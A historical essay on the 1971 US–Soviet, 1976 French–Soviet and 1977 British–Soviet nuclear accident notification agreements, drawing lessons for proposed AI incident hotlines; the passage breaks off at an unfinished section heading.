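# The French–Soviet, British–Soviet and India–Pakistan nuclear accident agreements, and what they suggest for AI incident notification

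## The 1971 US–Soviet agreement that the later ones followed

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, better known as the Accidents Measures Agreement. In nine articles the two governments promised to guard their nuclear weapons against accident and misuse, and to tell each other at once about incidents that might otherwise start a war. It was the first accident agreement, in which two nuclear-armed states promise to guard against nuclear weapon accidents and to tell each other of dangerous ones. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) lists only three others: France and the Soviet Union in 1976, Britain and the Soviet Union in 1977, and India and Pakistan in 2007. Each covers a single pair of nuclear-armed states, or "nuclear pair", which much of the literature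 calls a "dyad".

Writers on artificial intelligence now cite the 1971 agreement because in it two rivals agreed on how to handle accidents while they continued to compete. These writers are concerned with AI incidents, in which the development, use or theft of an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) treats the agreement as a model for the two countries, arguing that they could copy it without first discussing sensitive subjects such as export controls on advanced chips.

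### How an accident could look like an attack

In 1959 Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, completed a secret study of weapon safety. Its author, apparently a young physicist named Carl Carlson, put the chance of a bomb going off spontaneously, without human error, at one in a hundred million. He still worried that people might mistake an accident for "the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war" (National Security Archive, *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*, 2014). Two years later, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two multi-megaton bombs fell to the ground. The forces of the crash began the arming sequence in both. A single switch, still in its "safe" position, kept one bomb from exploding. In the other, the impact turned the same kind of switch to "armed" but also wrecked its contacts. If either bomb had exploded, American commanders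 would have had to work out quickly that no enemy had caused it.

The US warning system made this kind of confusion more likely, because a loss of contact was itself treated as a sign of attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) recounts a night in November 1961 when the headquarters of the US bomber force lost contact with the early warning radar at Thule, Greenland, and then with the air defence command in Colorado. The two failures together looked like the start of a war, and the force's whole alert fleet prepared for take-off. A bomber circling over Thule then contacted the radar station and confirmed that there had been no attack. Both failures were caused by a single faulty telephone switch in Colorado.

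The Military.com article *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026) explains that the United States kept a bomber over Thule so that its crew could judge whether a blackout at the base meant a technical fault or nuclear war. In January 1968 the bomber on that watch crashed near the base with four thermonuclear bombs aboard. None produced a nuclear explosion, but a detonation at the base would have knocked out both the radar and the aircraft whose crew could have explained the blackout.

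An unauthorised launch is harder still to tell from an attack, since a missile fired by a rogue officer follows the same path as one fired on orders. Nobody can recall the missile, and the Union of Concerned Scientists points out that it has no self-destruct mechanism. Only the government whose missile it is has evidence that the launch was unauthorised.

Time is short in all these cases. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser. Odom reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) (SIOP was the US plan for nuclear war) that one of three west coast radars had indicated with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The alarm was false, but the call left Odom wondering how to use "the remaining four or five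 minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

### What a notification duty adds to a hotline

Washington and Moscow had already set up a hotline, a communication link kept ready for urgent messages, in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Each government undertook to keep its own end working and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither undertook to send any. The American side deliberately avoided such a commitment. In a working paper of December 1962, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements* quotes, US officials thought it neither necessary nor desirable to specify in advance every situation in which the link might be used. The United States was therefore acting by choice when it used the hotline during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to head off a misunderstanding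 about its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean.

A notification duty requires a state to inform the other when a defined event happens. The notification threshold is the test an event must meet before the duty applies. With only a hotline, officials who have just lost control of a weapon must first argue about whether to admit it to an adversary. A duty settles much of that argument beforehand, leaving them to decide whether the event meets the threshold. The officials who receive the message also have less reason to suspect a ruse, because they can recognise it as one both governments had agreed to send.

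A duty to notify does not ensure that the message reaches the right people. In January 1995 Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a US submarine-launched missile. Russian nuclear forces went on full alert, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the case that holds the launch codes. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the information never reached the correct Russian personnel.

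The hotline and the 1971 agreement are both confidence-building measures in the broad sense of steps that make a state's actions easier for a rival to interpret without limiting its weapons. Ruhl calls both confidence-building measures, but Saradzhyan (2020), in *What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War?*, classes them as agreements on preventing military incidents and reserves the term for measures such as advance notice of strategic exercises.

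### The nine articles

The agreement's text and official commentary appear in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*.

**Article 1** requires each government to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its existing arrangements against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons under its control. Each government therefore sets its own standard, and neither has to describe its safeguards to the other or bring them up to a common level.

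**Article 2** sets out the central duty to notify. The two governments must tell each other "immediately" of an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that involves a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. Because the detonation need only be "possible", the duty can apply before anyone knows whether a weapon will go off. The second condition narrows the duty. After a crash like the one at Goldsboro, where both bombs landed on American soil and neither exploded, a US official could have concluded in good faith that there was no risk of war and no need to tell Moscow. Article 2 also obliges the state whose weapon is involved to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it before it does damage.

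**Article 3** requires a government to give immediate notice when its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when it sees signs of interference with those systems or the communications that serve them. The requirement again applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries. It is demanding because a government that fears an attack has to tell the suspected attacker what its sensors show, which reveals something about how well they work. In return, the government can ask the other side about the event while there is still time for an answer.

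**Article 4** requires advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond national territory "in the direction of the other Party". It does not cover tests that stay inside the country or those fired out to sea in another direction. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* describes the early agreements as covering "some, but not all" launches of strategic missiles. A missile can also appear to be heading for the other country when it is not. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-based missiles from near the Kuril Islands as an exercise, and data from an American sensor suggested that one was heading for the United States, so US officials convened a threat assessment conference. The two countries closed much of this gap in 1988, when they agreed to announce every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic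 missile, whatever its direction.

Article 5 covers unexplained nuclear incidents that the earlier articles miss. Each side must act in a way that reduces the chance of the other misreading its conduct. It "may" also inform the other side or ask for information when it judges that the danger of war warrants it, but it is not required to.

**Article 6** requires the two governments to make "primary use" of the hotline for urgent messages. For other messages they may choose any channel, including ordinary diplomacy. In 1987 they moved the launch notices under Article 4 to the new Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which were linked by fax. The text of that arrangement is in Friedersdorf (1988), *Letter Dated 8 March 1988 Addressed to the President of the Conference on Disarmament*.

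**Article 7** provides for consultations on how the agreement is working and on possible amendments. These are held "as mutually agreed", so either side can put off a meeting indefinitely. The 1987 agreement, by contrast, requires representatives of the two centres to meet at least once a year.

Articles 8 and 9 make the agreement unlimited in duration and bring it into force on signature. It has no withdrawal clause, whereas either side can leave the 1987 agreement on twelve months' written notice. In January 2020 Saradzhyan listed the 1971 agreement as still in force.

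### The code words of 1976

Five years after signing the agreement, the two governments standardized the urgent notices. A protocol of 30 September 1976, in effect from 30 March 1977, set out six short messages for the hotline, each consisting of the word ATOM and a number. The National Security Archive believes the protocol may have stayed entirely secret until the Jimmy Carter Presidential Library released it in 2013. A copy survives with a Pentagon paper by Colonel P. R. Drennon, *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977), which explains that the purpose was speed. A message of two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval, but the American side had been taking about ten minutes to translate official messages from Moscow. Under the protocol, each side already held the full text for each number.

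| Message | Event | Nearest article |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | Incident involving a possible nuclear detonation | 2 |
| ATOM 222 | Unidentified objects on missile warning systems | 3 |
| ATOM 333 | Interference with warning systems or their communications | 3 |
| ATOM 444 | Failed launch of a missile without a nuclear weapon, on a course the other side could misread | 5 |
| ATOM 555 | Unexplained nuclear incident; the sender wants the other side to clarify its actions | 5 |
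| ATOM 666 | Unexplained nuclear incident; the sender explains its own actions | 5 |

The protocol also added a duty to reply, which the 1971 text lacks. A government that receives ATOM 222, 333 or 555, which all ask for clarification, must urgently send whatever appropriate information it has. For the other three messages, it sends what "it deems necessary". ATOM 444 also covers a new case, a missile that goes astray without a nuclear weapon aboard. No article of the agreement mentions this case, though radar operators on the other side could not tell that the missile carried no nuclear weapon.

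### What the text leaves out

The agreement has no verification provisions. It gives neither side a right to inspect the other, and neither has to hand over records after an accident, so a government that did not report one would run little risk of exposure through the agreement. It also sets no penalties and creates no body to hear complaints.

The agreement also sets no deadline in hours. Articles 2 and 3 require notice "immediately", but they don't specify whether that means immediately after the accident, after the first report of it, or after officials decide that it could lead to war. Article 4 is looser still, since "in advance" could mean a month or a minute. The 1988 launch agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice, and Alberque and colleagues know of no reported disruption to it since it came into force. A fixed notice period is practical for a planned launch in a way that it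 isn't for an accident, so the comparison counts more against Article 4 than against Articles 2 and 3.

The drafters described the kinds of event that a government must report, rather than listing specific events, and added the condition about a risk of war. The six situations of 1976 mostly repeat those descriptions. A list would have made it easier to condemn a government for failing to report, but it would have missed any event nobody had thought of, which may be why the drafters included the phrase "any other unexplained incident".

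The agreement has so little to enforce it that it depends on self-interest. A government whose missile has gone astray has an overwhelming reason to say so, and would probably use the hotline even without a treaty. The motive is much weaker when an accident is only embarrassing. In a 1959 study, Carlson warned that an accidental detonation could provoke public and diplomatic reactions leading to a "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". Officials who share that worry will want to keep smaller accidents quiet too, and the risk-of-war condition allows them to. The duty to notify is therefore most reliable in the gravest cases, and rivals learn little about the near misses that come before them.

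The two governments declared in the preamble that their agreement was "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country". The agreement has no article allowing other countries to join.

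## Why France and Britain could not join the 1971 agreement

The American negotiators refused to allow accession (joining an existing agreement as a further party) to the 1971 agreement. Soviet negotiators had raised the idea in April 1971. By March 1972, French officials were considering joining, and British officials had asked about it. The US government opposed accession by any country, though it accepted that France could make its own agreement with Moscow. Its reasons appear in a short file of White House papers that stayed secret for nearly four decades.

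### The French enquiry of March 1972

Hervé Alphand, the top official at the French foreign ministry, had recently been to Moscow. He told Watson, the American ambassador in Paris, that the French had discussed the agreement with the Soviets and were seriously thinking of joining. On 3 March the State Department cabled Watson to leave no doubt about the American position. He was to mention "complexities" and suggest that the French embassy raise the matter in Washington. The cable listed "UK queries on this same question of accession" among the difficulties. The file contains nothing else about Britain, so it does not show whether the British wanted to join.

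Three days later Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who worked for President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, advised Kissinger on how to respond. In *French Interest in Adhering to US-Soviet Accident Agreement* (Sonnenfeldt, 1972), he called the issue "troublesome". The United States had no interest in France joining, but President Georges Pompidou was already irritated by American monetary policy, and Sonnenfeldt did not want to offend him needlessly. The question had first come up the previous September, when the French foreign minister, Maurice Schumann, visited the United States. American officials had agreed then to play it down.

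By that September it was too late to change the text. The National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), a directive of 4 August, instructed the American delegation that the agreement could not be signed until allies and Congress had been consulted. Their reactions could affect the timing, publicity and procedure of the signing, but the delegation could initial the text as soon as Washington approved it. The White House announced the agreement on 24 September and the two foreign ministers signed it six days later, according to an editors' note to Smith (1971), *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*. An ally that wanted to take part could then only ask to join a finished agreement, which would have required the consent of both signatories.

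Sonnenfeldt refused mainly because the Soviet Union might turn wider membership into "a scheme that isolates the Chinese". He also argued that an agreement among allies should not be identical to one between antagonists, especially since Washington was by then discussing nuclear safety with the French.

On 11 March Kissinger put both points to Watson in a private message, so that Watson could explain them to Pompidou. He added that the problems covered by the agreement were hardly likely to arise between allies in close contact. The same day he told a government committee to draft a statement explaining "frankly" why the United States opposed third parties joining. Nixon did not want to take any initiative, so officials were to keep the statement in reserve in case the French asked again. The file contains no formal French application.

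Neither Kissinger nor Sonnenfeldt objected to a separate French–Soviet agreement. Sonnenfeldt thought the United States could not stop one, and should not try if the French felt their security or self-respect required it. Kissinger offered to consult with the French, drawing on American experience. France also had its own channel to Moscow. In October 1970 Pompidou had signed a protocol there on regular political consultations, as NZPA-Reuter's *Accord in Moscow* reported.

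France's interest in joining is surprising. The French researcher Jean Klein (1972), in *Désarmement ou « Arms Control »*, described a long-standing French distrust of arms control as the superpowers practised it. France had left its seat at the Geneva disarmament talks empty since 1962, and President Charles de Gaulle had refused to endorse a test ban that would confirm the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. Klein argued that other states would not subscribe to arrangements negotiated without them, yet Alphand was considering joining one. A possible explanation is that France would have given up little, since the agreement set no limit on anyone's weapons, and would have become an equal party beside the two largest nuclear powers. Sonnenfeldt's remark about self-respect is consistent with this, but it is an American's guess at French motives.

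### What the Soviet negotiators had wanted

Kissinger told Watson that the Soviets had tried throughout the talks to word the text so that other countries could join. A staff note from the previous August, filed with the CIA Reading Room's *Talking Points* (1971), describes a more modest effort. The Soviets had raised an accession clause in April 1971 but did not return to it after the Americans told them not to propose it formally.

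Kissinger may also have been thinking of Soviet wording, later changed by the Americans, that suggested the two governments would report to each other on the nuclear activities of third countries. This was probably the original Soviet version of Article 5, which covered "all other situations involving nuclear weapons". The agreed version refers only to unexplained nuclear incidents.

Two earlier Soviet proposals gave the Americans stronger grounds for suspicion about China. In June 1970 Kissinger reported to Nixon that the Soviet idea of a limited arms agreement would restrict missile defences to protection against attacks by third countries. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside the passage, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. In July the Soviet Union proposed joint action against any third country that made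 a "provocative attack", meaning a strike intended to start a war between the superpowers, and the United States rejected the idea completely. Kissinger's staff considered the July proposal more relevant to the "China problem" than the accession clause, and anyone who remembered that proposal would have read the clause with suspicion.

In June 1971, while the accident talks were still under way, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave Nixon a note calling for a nuclear disarmament conference of all five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Soviet diplomats were delivering the same note in Paris, London and Beijing that day. Nixon promised to consider it seriously but told Dobrynin that "the real issue is the Two-Power relationship", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the President's Files*.

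It is hard to tell from this invitation whether the Soviet leaders wanted China to take part or expected it to refuse and take the blame. The American papers record what Soviet diplomats proposed, but the Americans inferred the plan to isolate China.

Moscow also had a motive unrelated to China. British and French signatures on an accident agreement would have given Soviet negotiators a precedent to cite when they sought to bring British and French nuclear forces into arms control. The PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute, traces repeated Soviet and later Russian demands for this, starting with the strategic arms talks that produced the 1971 agreement, and concludes that Moscow often used the issue as a bargaining tool. France and Britain resisted constraints on their own forces throughout, so their interest in the accident agreement did not mean they would have welcomed the wider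 Soviet demand.

### China's position

Six weeks before the signing, on 16 August 1971, Kissinger met the Chinese ambassador in Paris, Huang Chen, to prepare for Nixon's visit to Beijing. According to his talking points, the United States had been "scrupulous" in keeping references to third countries out of the accident agreement and had rejected an accession clause, because it did not want to appear to be making joint moves with the Russians "with respect to others". They also included an offer to China of the same type of agreement. Kissinger's report to Nixon, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, mentions the offer but no Chinese reply, and China never signed an accident agreement with any country.

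On 7 August, Chinese leaders publicly rejected the five-power conference, a decision Klein attributes to their hostility to discussing disarmament in a small group. In the same statement, which The Nanjinger summarises, they called for a world summit on the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. They also wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to pledge never to use them first. It would have been awkward for them to join an agreement that left every weapon in place and only required its owner to handle it carefully. When the Soviet Union then proposed a world disarmament conference at the United Nations, China opposed that text too, and Moscow withdrew it in favour of a compromise.

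China did not want a separate agreement with Washington either. In 1973 Nixon and Kissinger suggested a US–Chinese accord to ease Chinese concern about US–Soviet cooperation on preventing nuclear war. Under the accord, each country would consult the other before negotiations that could affect it. China rejected it, according to *China, June 1973–September 1974*, a volume of American diplomatic documents.

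Kissinger was therefore probably right that China would not have joined the 1971 agreement. Whether its absence would have mattered depended heavily on timing. Sonnenfeldt wrote his memo about a week after Nixon came home from China. If France and Britain had then joined an agreement that Moscow was promoting to all the nuclear powers, Chinese leaders could have concluded that Kissinger's assurances of the previous August were worthless. Without a new relationship with China to protect, the US government would have had much less to lose.

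Opening an agreement to all states creates a problem even without the politics of 1972, because a state that stays out has to explain why, and a rival can exploit its refusal. Two governments that want to stay on good terms with a third may therefore prefer an agreement that no other state can join.

### Reasons that apply to any two rivals

The argument about allies depends much less on the politics of 1972. For example, the Article 3 duty to report unidentified objects on warning systems would have been almost useless between the United States and France. If France had joined, the agreement would have covered three pairs of states, one of them allies. With all five nuclear powers, it would have covered ten pairs, three of them among the United States, Britain and France. The drafters would have had to decide which duties applied within each pair, and which governments to notify of an accident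 that only one was likely to mistake for an attack.

That is a better reason to draft an open agreement carefully than to have none. The risk-of-war conditions would have excluded most pointless notices between allies, and the few that remained would have done little harm. The stronger part of the argument is that allies can tell each other far more about their weapons than adversaries can. Sonnenfeldt had the nuclear safety talks with France in mind, but any state that deals with both allies and rivals has reason to keep its arrangements with each separate.

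Moscow revived the question in 1973, after the superpowers signed a further agreement on the prevention of nuclear war, when Soviet diplomats suggested that Britain join it. Fred Iklé, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, warned Kissinger that similar approaches to other friendly governments could produce responses "hard to control for us". Iklé too thought that the Soviet aim might be to isolate Beijing. He recommended telling Moscow that the agreement had no provision for accession and that neither side should seek endorsements from other countries without the other side's full consent. The State Department was already preparing a telegram to discourage London.

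Iklé headed a different agency and reached the same view of Soviet intentions, so his memo supports the account in the 1972 file. It also shows a concern about control over the agreement itself, which Kissinger's message to Watson hardly mentions. Another party would have had a say in how to interpret the text and whether to amend it. Two rivals who have only just managed to agree have good reason to avoid that in any period.

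Keeping others out could strengthen the suspicion that two powers were settling the world's affairs between themselves. Kissinger used the fact that the agreement was closed to other states to reassure China on this point, but a French critic such as Klein saw bilateral deals as part of the problem. The Americans tried another remedy in the 1973 agreement. A US commentary on the draft, in the CIA Reading Room, lists avoiding any impression of joint US–Soviet rule among the American aims. It also reports that the negotiators had made every obligation between the two parties apply to third countries, so other states gained a promise of restraint without becoming parties. The 1971 duties would have been harder to extend in this way, because an urgent warning needs a communication link to each government receiving it.

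A British government file from 1982 includes a draft of a wider, five-power agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war, according to the catalogue entry in History Commons' *Eastern European and Soviet Department* (1982). The five powers never concluded such an agreement.

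## The French–Soviet exchange of letters of 1976

France and the Soviet Union made their own nuclear accident agreement on 16 July 1976, four years after the United States refused to let other countries join the 1971 US–Soviet agreement. The French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, and his Soviet counterpart, Andrei Gromyko, exchanged letters containing the same five numbered undertakings. Both letters and a covering note fit on a single page of the UN Security Council's *Supplement for July, August and September 1976* (1977), a volume of papers sent to the Council.

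### Why France wanted an agreement

The letters mention only one step in the negotiation, a conversation between the two ministers on 28 April 1976. The exchange followed eleven weeks later. That is quick for a nuclear agreement, but the drafters had the 1971 text as a model and took its paragraph on safeguards almost word for word.

Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, president since May 1974, continued the French practice of regular meetings with Soviet leaders. He received Leonid Brezhnev at Rambouillet, near Paris, in December 1974 and travelled to Moscow in October 1975. Neither leader signed the letters, which do not show whether the two men had discussed nuclear accidents.

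The relationship went back to Charles de Gaulle, who toured the Soviet Union in the summer of 1966, a few months after announcing that France would leave NATO's integrated military command. Lipkin (2016), in *Charles de Gaulle's Visit to the Soviet Union*, considers the resulting "special relations" to be one of the decade's best examples of peaceful convergence between East and West. Soviet diplomats had also raised the idea of letting other countries join the 1971 agreement, so they had little reason to turn France down.

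French motives are harder to explain. In 1976 France was still staying away from the Geneva disarmament talks, and it did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. French governments had built a nuclear force to keep decisions about war in their own hands. France's *National report pursuant to actions 5, 20 and 21* (2022), written for the other members of the treaty, still gives one purpose of the force as guaranteeing the country's "decision-making autonomy and freedom of action". Limits on weapons threatened that freedom, because any negotiation would have begun by comparing France's small arsenal with a very large one. French diplomats were still making this point in 2026, when France backed talks on strategic stability only "on an equitable basis", given the "disproportionate arsenals" of other nuclear powers.

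A promise to report accidents doesn't raise that problem, since the same wording can apply to a country with a hundred warheads and one with ten thousand. France also gained some recognition, because each letter refers to the "special responsibilities" of France and the Soviet Union "as nuclear Powers", a phrase with no counterpart in the 1971 preamble. Gromyko's signature under those words was valuable to a French government that had objected to the two superpowers settling nuclear questions between themselves.

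France also had practical reasons for an agreement, since its own nuclear weapons could be involved in an accident. By 1976 it had missile submarines, bombers and land-based missiles in silos on the Plateau d'Albion, in south-eastern France. A later report by France (2014) dates the end of permanent high alert to the removal of those silo missiles, a step announced in 1996. But French officials would probably have asked for a fuller text if safety had been their main concern.

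### The five undertakings

In the first undertaking, each government promises to maintain its existing safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use and "possibly" improve them, "as it deems necessary". The word "possibly" makes this slightly weaker than the 1971 version. Neither side can check the other's safeguards, and France keeps its own largely secret. Its 2022 report mentions strict procedures to prevent anyone from using a weapon without the president's order, but says their sensitivity limits what it can disclose. The European Leadership Network (2025), a think tank, held a workshop on such measures, including the French system of *contrôle gouvernemental* (government control), partly to consider whether they could become a subject for talks, either bilateral or among the five nuclear-weapon states.

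The second undertaking requires each government to notify the other immediately of "any accidental occurrence or any other unexplained incident" that meets two conditions. The incident must be one that "could lead to the explosion of one of their nuclear weapons" and that "could be construed as likely to have harmful effects on the other Party".

The phrase about harmful effects replaces the 1971 condition about a risk of nuclear war. The 1971 preamble, in the text published by the U.S. Department of State, opens with the "devastating consequences" of such a war, but neither the French nor the Soviet letter mentions war. The change broadens the duty to notify in some cases. Suppose a fire broke out on a Soviet missile submarine off Brittany and threatened to set off a warhead. Moscow would have to tell Paris even if everyone could see that it was an accident, because blast and fallout might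 reach French territory.

In other cases the duty is narrower. If a warhead exploded in its silo on the Plateau d'Albion, the fallout might never reach the Soviet Union, but French leaders could believe for some minutes that they were under attack, and Moscow would badly need to know what they thought had happened. The 1971 wording would clearly require a message. Under the letters, France would have to send one only if the danger of a mistaken French retaliation counts as a harmful effect. The words "could be construed" favour a broad reading, but the drafters didn't specify whose interpretation counts.

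The wording also leaves a gap for unauthorised launches. The first undertaking covers unauthorised use, but the second refers only to accidental and unexplained events. If an officer fired a missile without orders and his government knew what he had done, the launch would be neither accidental nor unexplained. No government is likely to rely on that argument while a missile is in flight, and the 1971 text avoids the gap by listing unauthorised incidents separately.

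The third undertaking applies after any unexplained nuclear incident. Each side must act in a way that avoids, "as far as possible", its actions being misinterpreted by the other. Either side may volunteer information or request whatever it "considers necessary". The 1971 agreement allows such requests when a government judges that the danger of war warrants them, a condition the letters omit. The letters do not oblige either side to answer.

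The last two undertakings commit the governments to make "primary use" of their existing direct communications link for urgent information, and to consider together how to improve it.

### Which 1971 duties are missing

The letters do not require either country to report alerts from missile warning systems. In 1976 a missile rising from the Atlantic could have come from an American, British or French submarine. If Soviet radar operators had detected one they could not identify, the 1971 agreement would have required Moscow to alert Washington if it saw a risk of war between the two countries, but nothing would have required it to alert Paris. Moscow could have asked Paris about the missile under the third undertaking if it considered a radar track a "nuclear incident".

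One likely reason for the omission is that nearly all the reports would have gone from Moscow to Paris, because the Soviet Union had a network of missile warning radars and France had nothing comparable. French forces may also have depended less on warning. The 2014 report rejects "launch on warning", the practice of firing as soon as sensors indicate an attack, although it describes French policy in 2014, not in 1976.

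The letters also omit missile launch notices. This matters less, because the 1971 duty covers only launches toward the other party, and France tested its long-range missiles by firing them west over the Atlantic. France now announces its launches through the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement from 2002 to which Russia also subscribes. According to its two reports, France gave 36 notices in about four years from January 2010 and 75 between January 2015 and November 2021, covering every French space and ballistic missile launch in those periods. Russia therefore receives more launch notices from France than a copy of Article 4 would have required, but the code is not legally binding.

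The letters also omit the duties to report interference with warning systems and to disarm or destroy a weapon involved in an accident. They replace the general consultations of Article 7 with a promise to discuss better communications.

### The Paris–Moscow hotline

France and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their direct link in 1966, the year of de Gaulle's visit. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* attributes the link to the proven usefulness of the Washington–Moscow line, and dates a British link to Moscow to the following year. France had a hotline for a decade before it had a notification duty. The 1976 letters gave the line a specific use, as the 1971 agreement had done for the American one.

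The letters place the two ends of the link in the Élysée Palace, the French president's office, and the Kremlin. That suits the French system, in which the president alone sets the alert level of the nuclear forces and decides whether to use them. A Soviet warning would arrive close to the person who had to act on it. But news of a French accident would have to reach the Élysée from an air base or submarine before anyone could send a warning to the Kremlin.

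The letters do not specify how to word a message or which language to use. The French and Soviet governments left these questions to the discussions promised in the fifth undertaking. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with them that September by agreeing on numbered ATOM messages.

### An agreement made of two letters

An exchange of letters can bind governments as firmly as a formal treaty if they intend it to. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whether in one document or several. Sauvagnargues and Gromyko each proposed that his letter and the other's reply should "constitute an agreement", in force from that day. The journal *International Legal Materials* reprinted the text as *Agreement on Prevention of Accidental or Unauthorized Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1977), with a note that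 the exchange "constitutes the Agreement".

In an exchange of letters, one government usually proposes terms and the other writes back to accept them. Here both ministers wrote as the proposer, so neither country appears as the one that asked for the agreement.

Using letters also avoided a long approval process. The French constitution lets the government conclude many agreements without ratification, and parliament has to approve only certain kinds, such as those that commit public money or change the law. The five undertakings in the letters, which covered safeguards and messages, did neither. The letters may also have suited France politically, since they looked less like the arms control treaties that French governments had criticised for years.

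On 2 August the acting heads of the two countries' missions in New York, Jacques Lecompt and Mikhail Kharlamov, jointly asked the president of the Security Council to issue the letters as an official document. It became S/12161, dated 4 August. The two diplomats gave no reason and did not ask for a debate. The Council's index links many of that summer's papers to disputes before the Council, such as Cyprus and Western Sahara, but lists this one only as "concerning disarmament".

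Circulating a text in this way does not register it as a treaty. The UN Charter requires member states to register their agreements with the UN Secretariat, and a state cannot invoke an unregistered agreement before a UN body. The United States registered the 1971 agreement on 5 January 1972 (United Nations Treaty Series, *Accord entre les États-Unis d'Amérique et l'Union des Républiques socialistes soviétiques*, 1972).

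Publicity is a more plausible reason for going to the Council. A joint submission gave other governments a single text that both sides had endorsed. France was not attending the Geneva disarmament talks in 1976, which might otherwise have been a more natural place for it. The United States later sent the 1987 agreement on risk reduction centres to the successor body of those talks. Both France and the Soviet Union held permanent seats on the Security Council. Publication had at least one effect within months. In November, the MP Frank Allaun asked in the British parliament whether his government had studied the Franco-Soviet agreement and would propose one like it (Hansard, 1976).

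### Whether the agreement is still in force

The agreement is probably still in force, though neither government appears to have confirmed this in recent years. The letters set no expiry date, and neither France nor Russia has publicly withdrawn. In January 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, Russia told foreign governments that it would continue to carry out Soviet treaties.

The letters have no exit clause either. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can leave a treaty without one only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. France has never joined the convention, so the rule would bind it only as customary law, and lawyers disagree about whether the rule is customary.

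The French official reports of 2014 and 2022 each have a section on transparency and confidence-building measures, which lists France's doctrine, the size of its arsenal, visits to dismantled sites and its launch notices. Neither section mentions the 1976 letters or the Paris–Moscow link. This omission is only weak evidence that the agreement has lapsed, because the sections mostly cover what France discloses to all members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It does suggest that the agreement plays little part in current French diplomacy, since a government seeking credit for reducing risk would have reason to cite it.

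France has tried to keep some contact with Russia on nuclear risks since the invasion of Ukraine. It reported in 2022 that the five nuclear-weapon states had suspended their joint work because of the war, but that their experts could still discuss doctrine and risk reduction, to avoid "shutting down communication channels". At the close of the treaty's 2026 review conference, France reported that the five had committed to a substantive dialogue on building confidence and reducing strategic risks. It was due to chair their meetings from that summer. This does not confirm that the 1976 agreement is in force, but France would have little to gain from renouncing it under this policy.

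## The British–Soviet agreement of 1977

Britain and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on the prevention of accidental nuclear war in Moscow on 10 October 1977, almost fifteen months after the French–Soviet exchange of letters, and it took effect the same day. SIPRI's *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1978), the yearbook of a Stockholm peace research institute, lists eighteen major post-war agreements related to arms control, of which this was the only one to enter into force in 1977. The Soviet Union now had accident agreements with all three Western nuclear powers. Each pair of states had negotiated its own text on the same subject, and neither France nor Britain had joined the US–Soviet agreement.

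### Frank Allaun's questions

On 8 July 1976, before France had signed its agreement, Frank Allaun, a Labour MP and longtime campaigner against nuclear weapons, asked the Labour government whether it would propose a similar one between Britain and the Soviet Union. Hansard (1976), the official report of Parliament's proceedings, records that Roy Hattersley, a Foreign Office minister, looked forward to studying the French agreement "when it is concluded" and would then consider whether Britain should have one too. When Allaun asked again after France signed, Hattersley answered only "I am studying this matter" (Hansard, *nuclear warfare*).

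By November David Owen had replaced Hattersley. Owen promised to inform Allaun when the government had finished considering "an initiative of this kind" (Hansard). Allaun then turned to the Ministry of Defence, citing both the American and the French agreements. In January the defence secretary, Fred Mulley, said he had nothing to add to Owen's reply (Hansard, 1977). In March a junior defence minister, John Gilbert, said he had nothing to add to Mulley's (Hansard, 1977).

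When Allaun asked why the decision was taking so long, Mulley replied, according to Hansard, that the implications of such a treaty required "the fullest consideration by all those concerned", which took time. Mulley referred to Owen as foreign secretary, a post Owen took up in February 1977, so the government was still publicly undecided less than eight months before the signing.

These answers show that from the summer of 1976 ministers were willing to consider an agreement. Owen and Mulley both spoke of an "initiative", which suggests that they expected Britain to approach Moscow. The answers don't show that Allaun persuaded anyone. Four years earlier, British officials had asked Washington about joining the 1971 agreement, so they would have noticed the French one anyway.

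The British government took fifteen months from Hattersley's first answer, far longer than the eleven weeks recorded for the French negotiation, although it already had two texts to work from. Mulley's "all those concerned" may account for some of the delay, but it is unclear whether he meant other ministries, Britain's allies or both.

### Why the two governments agreed

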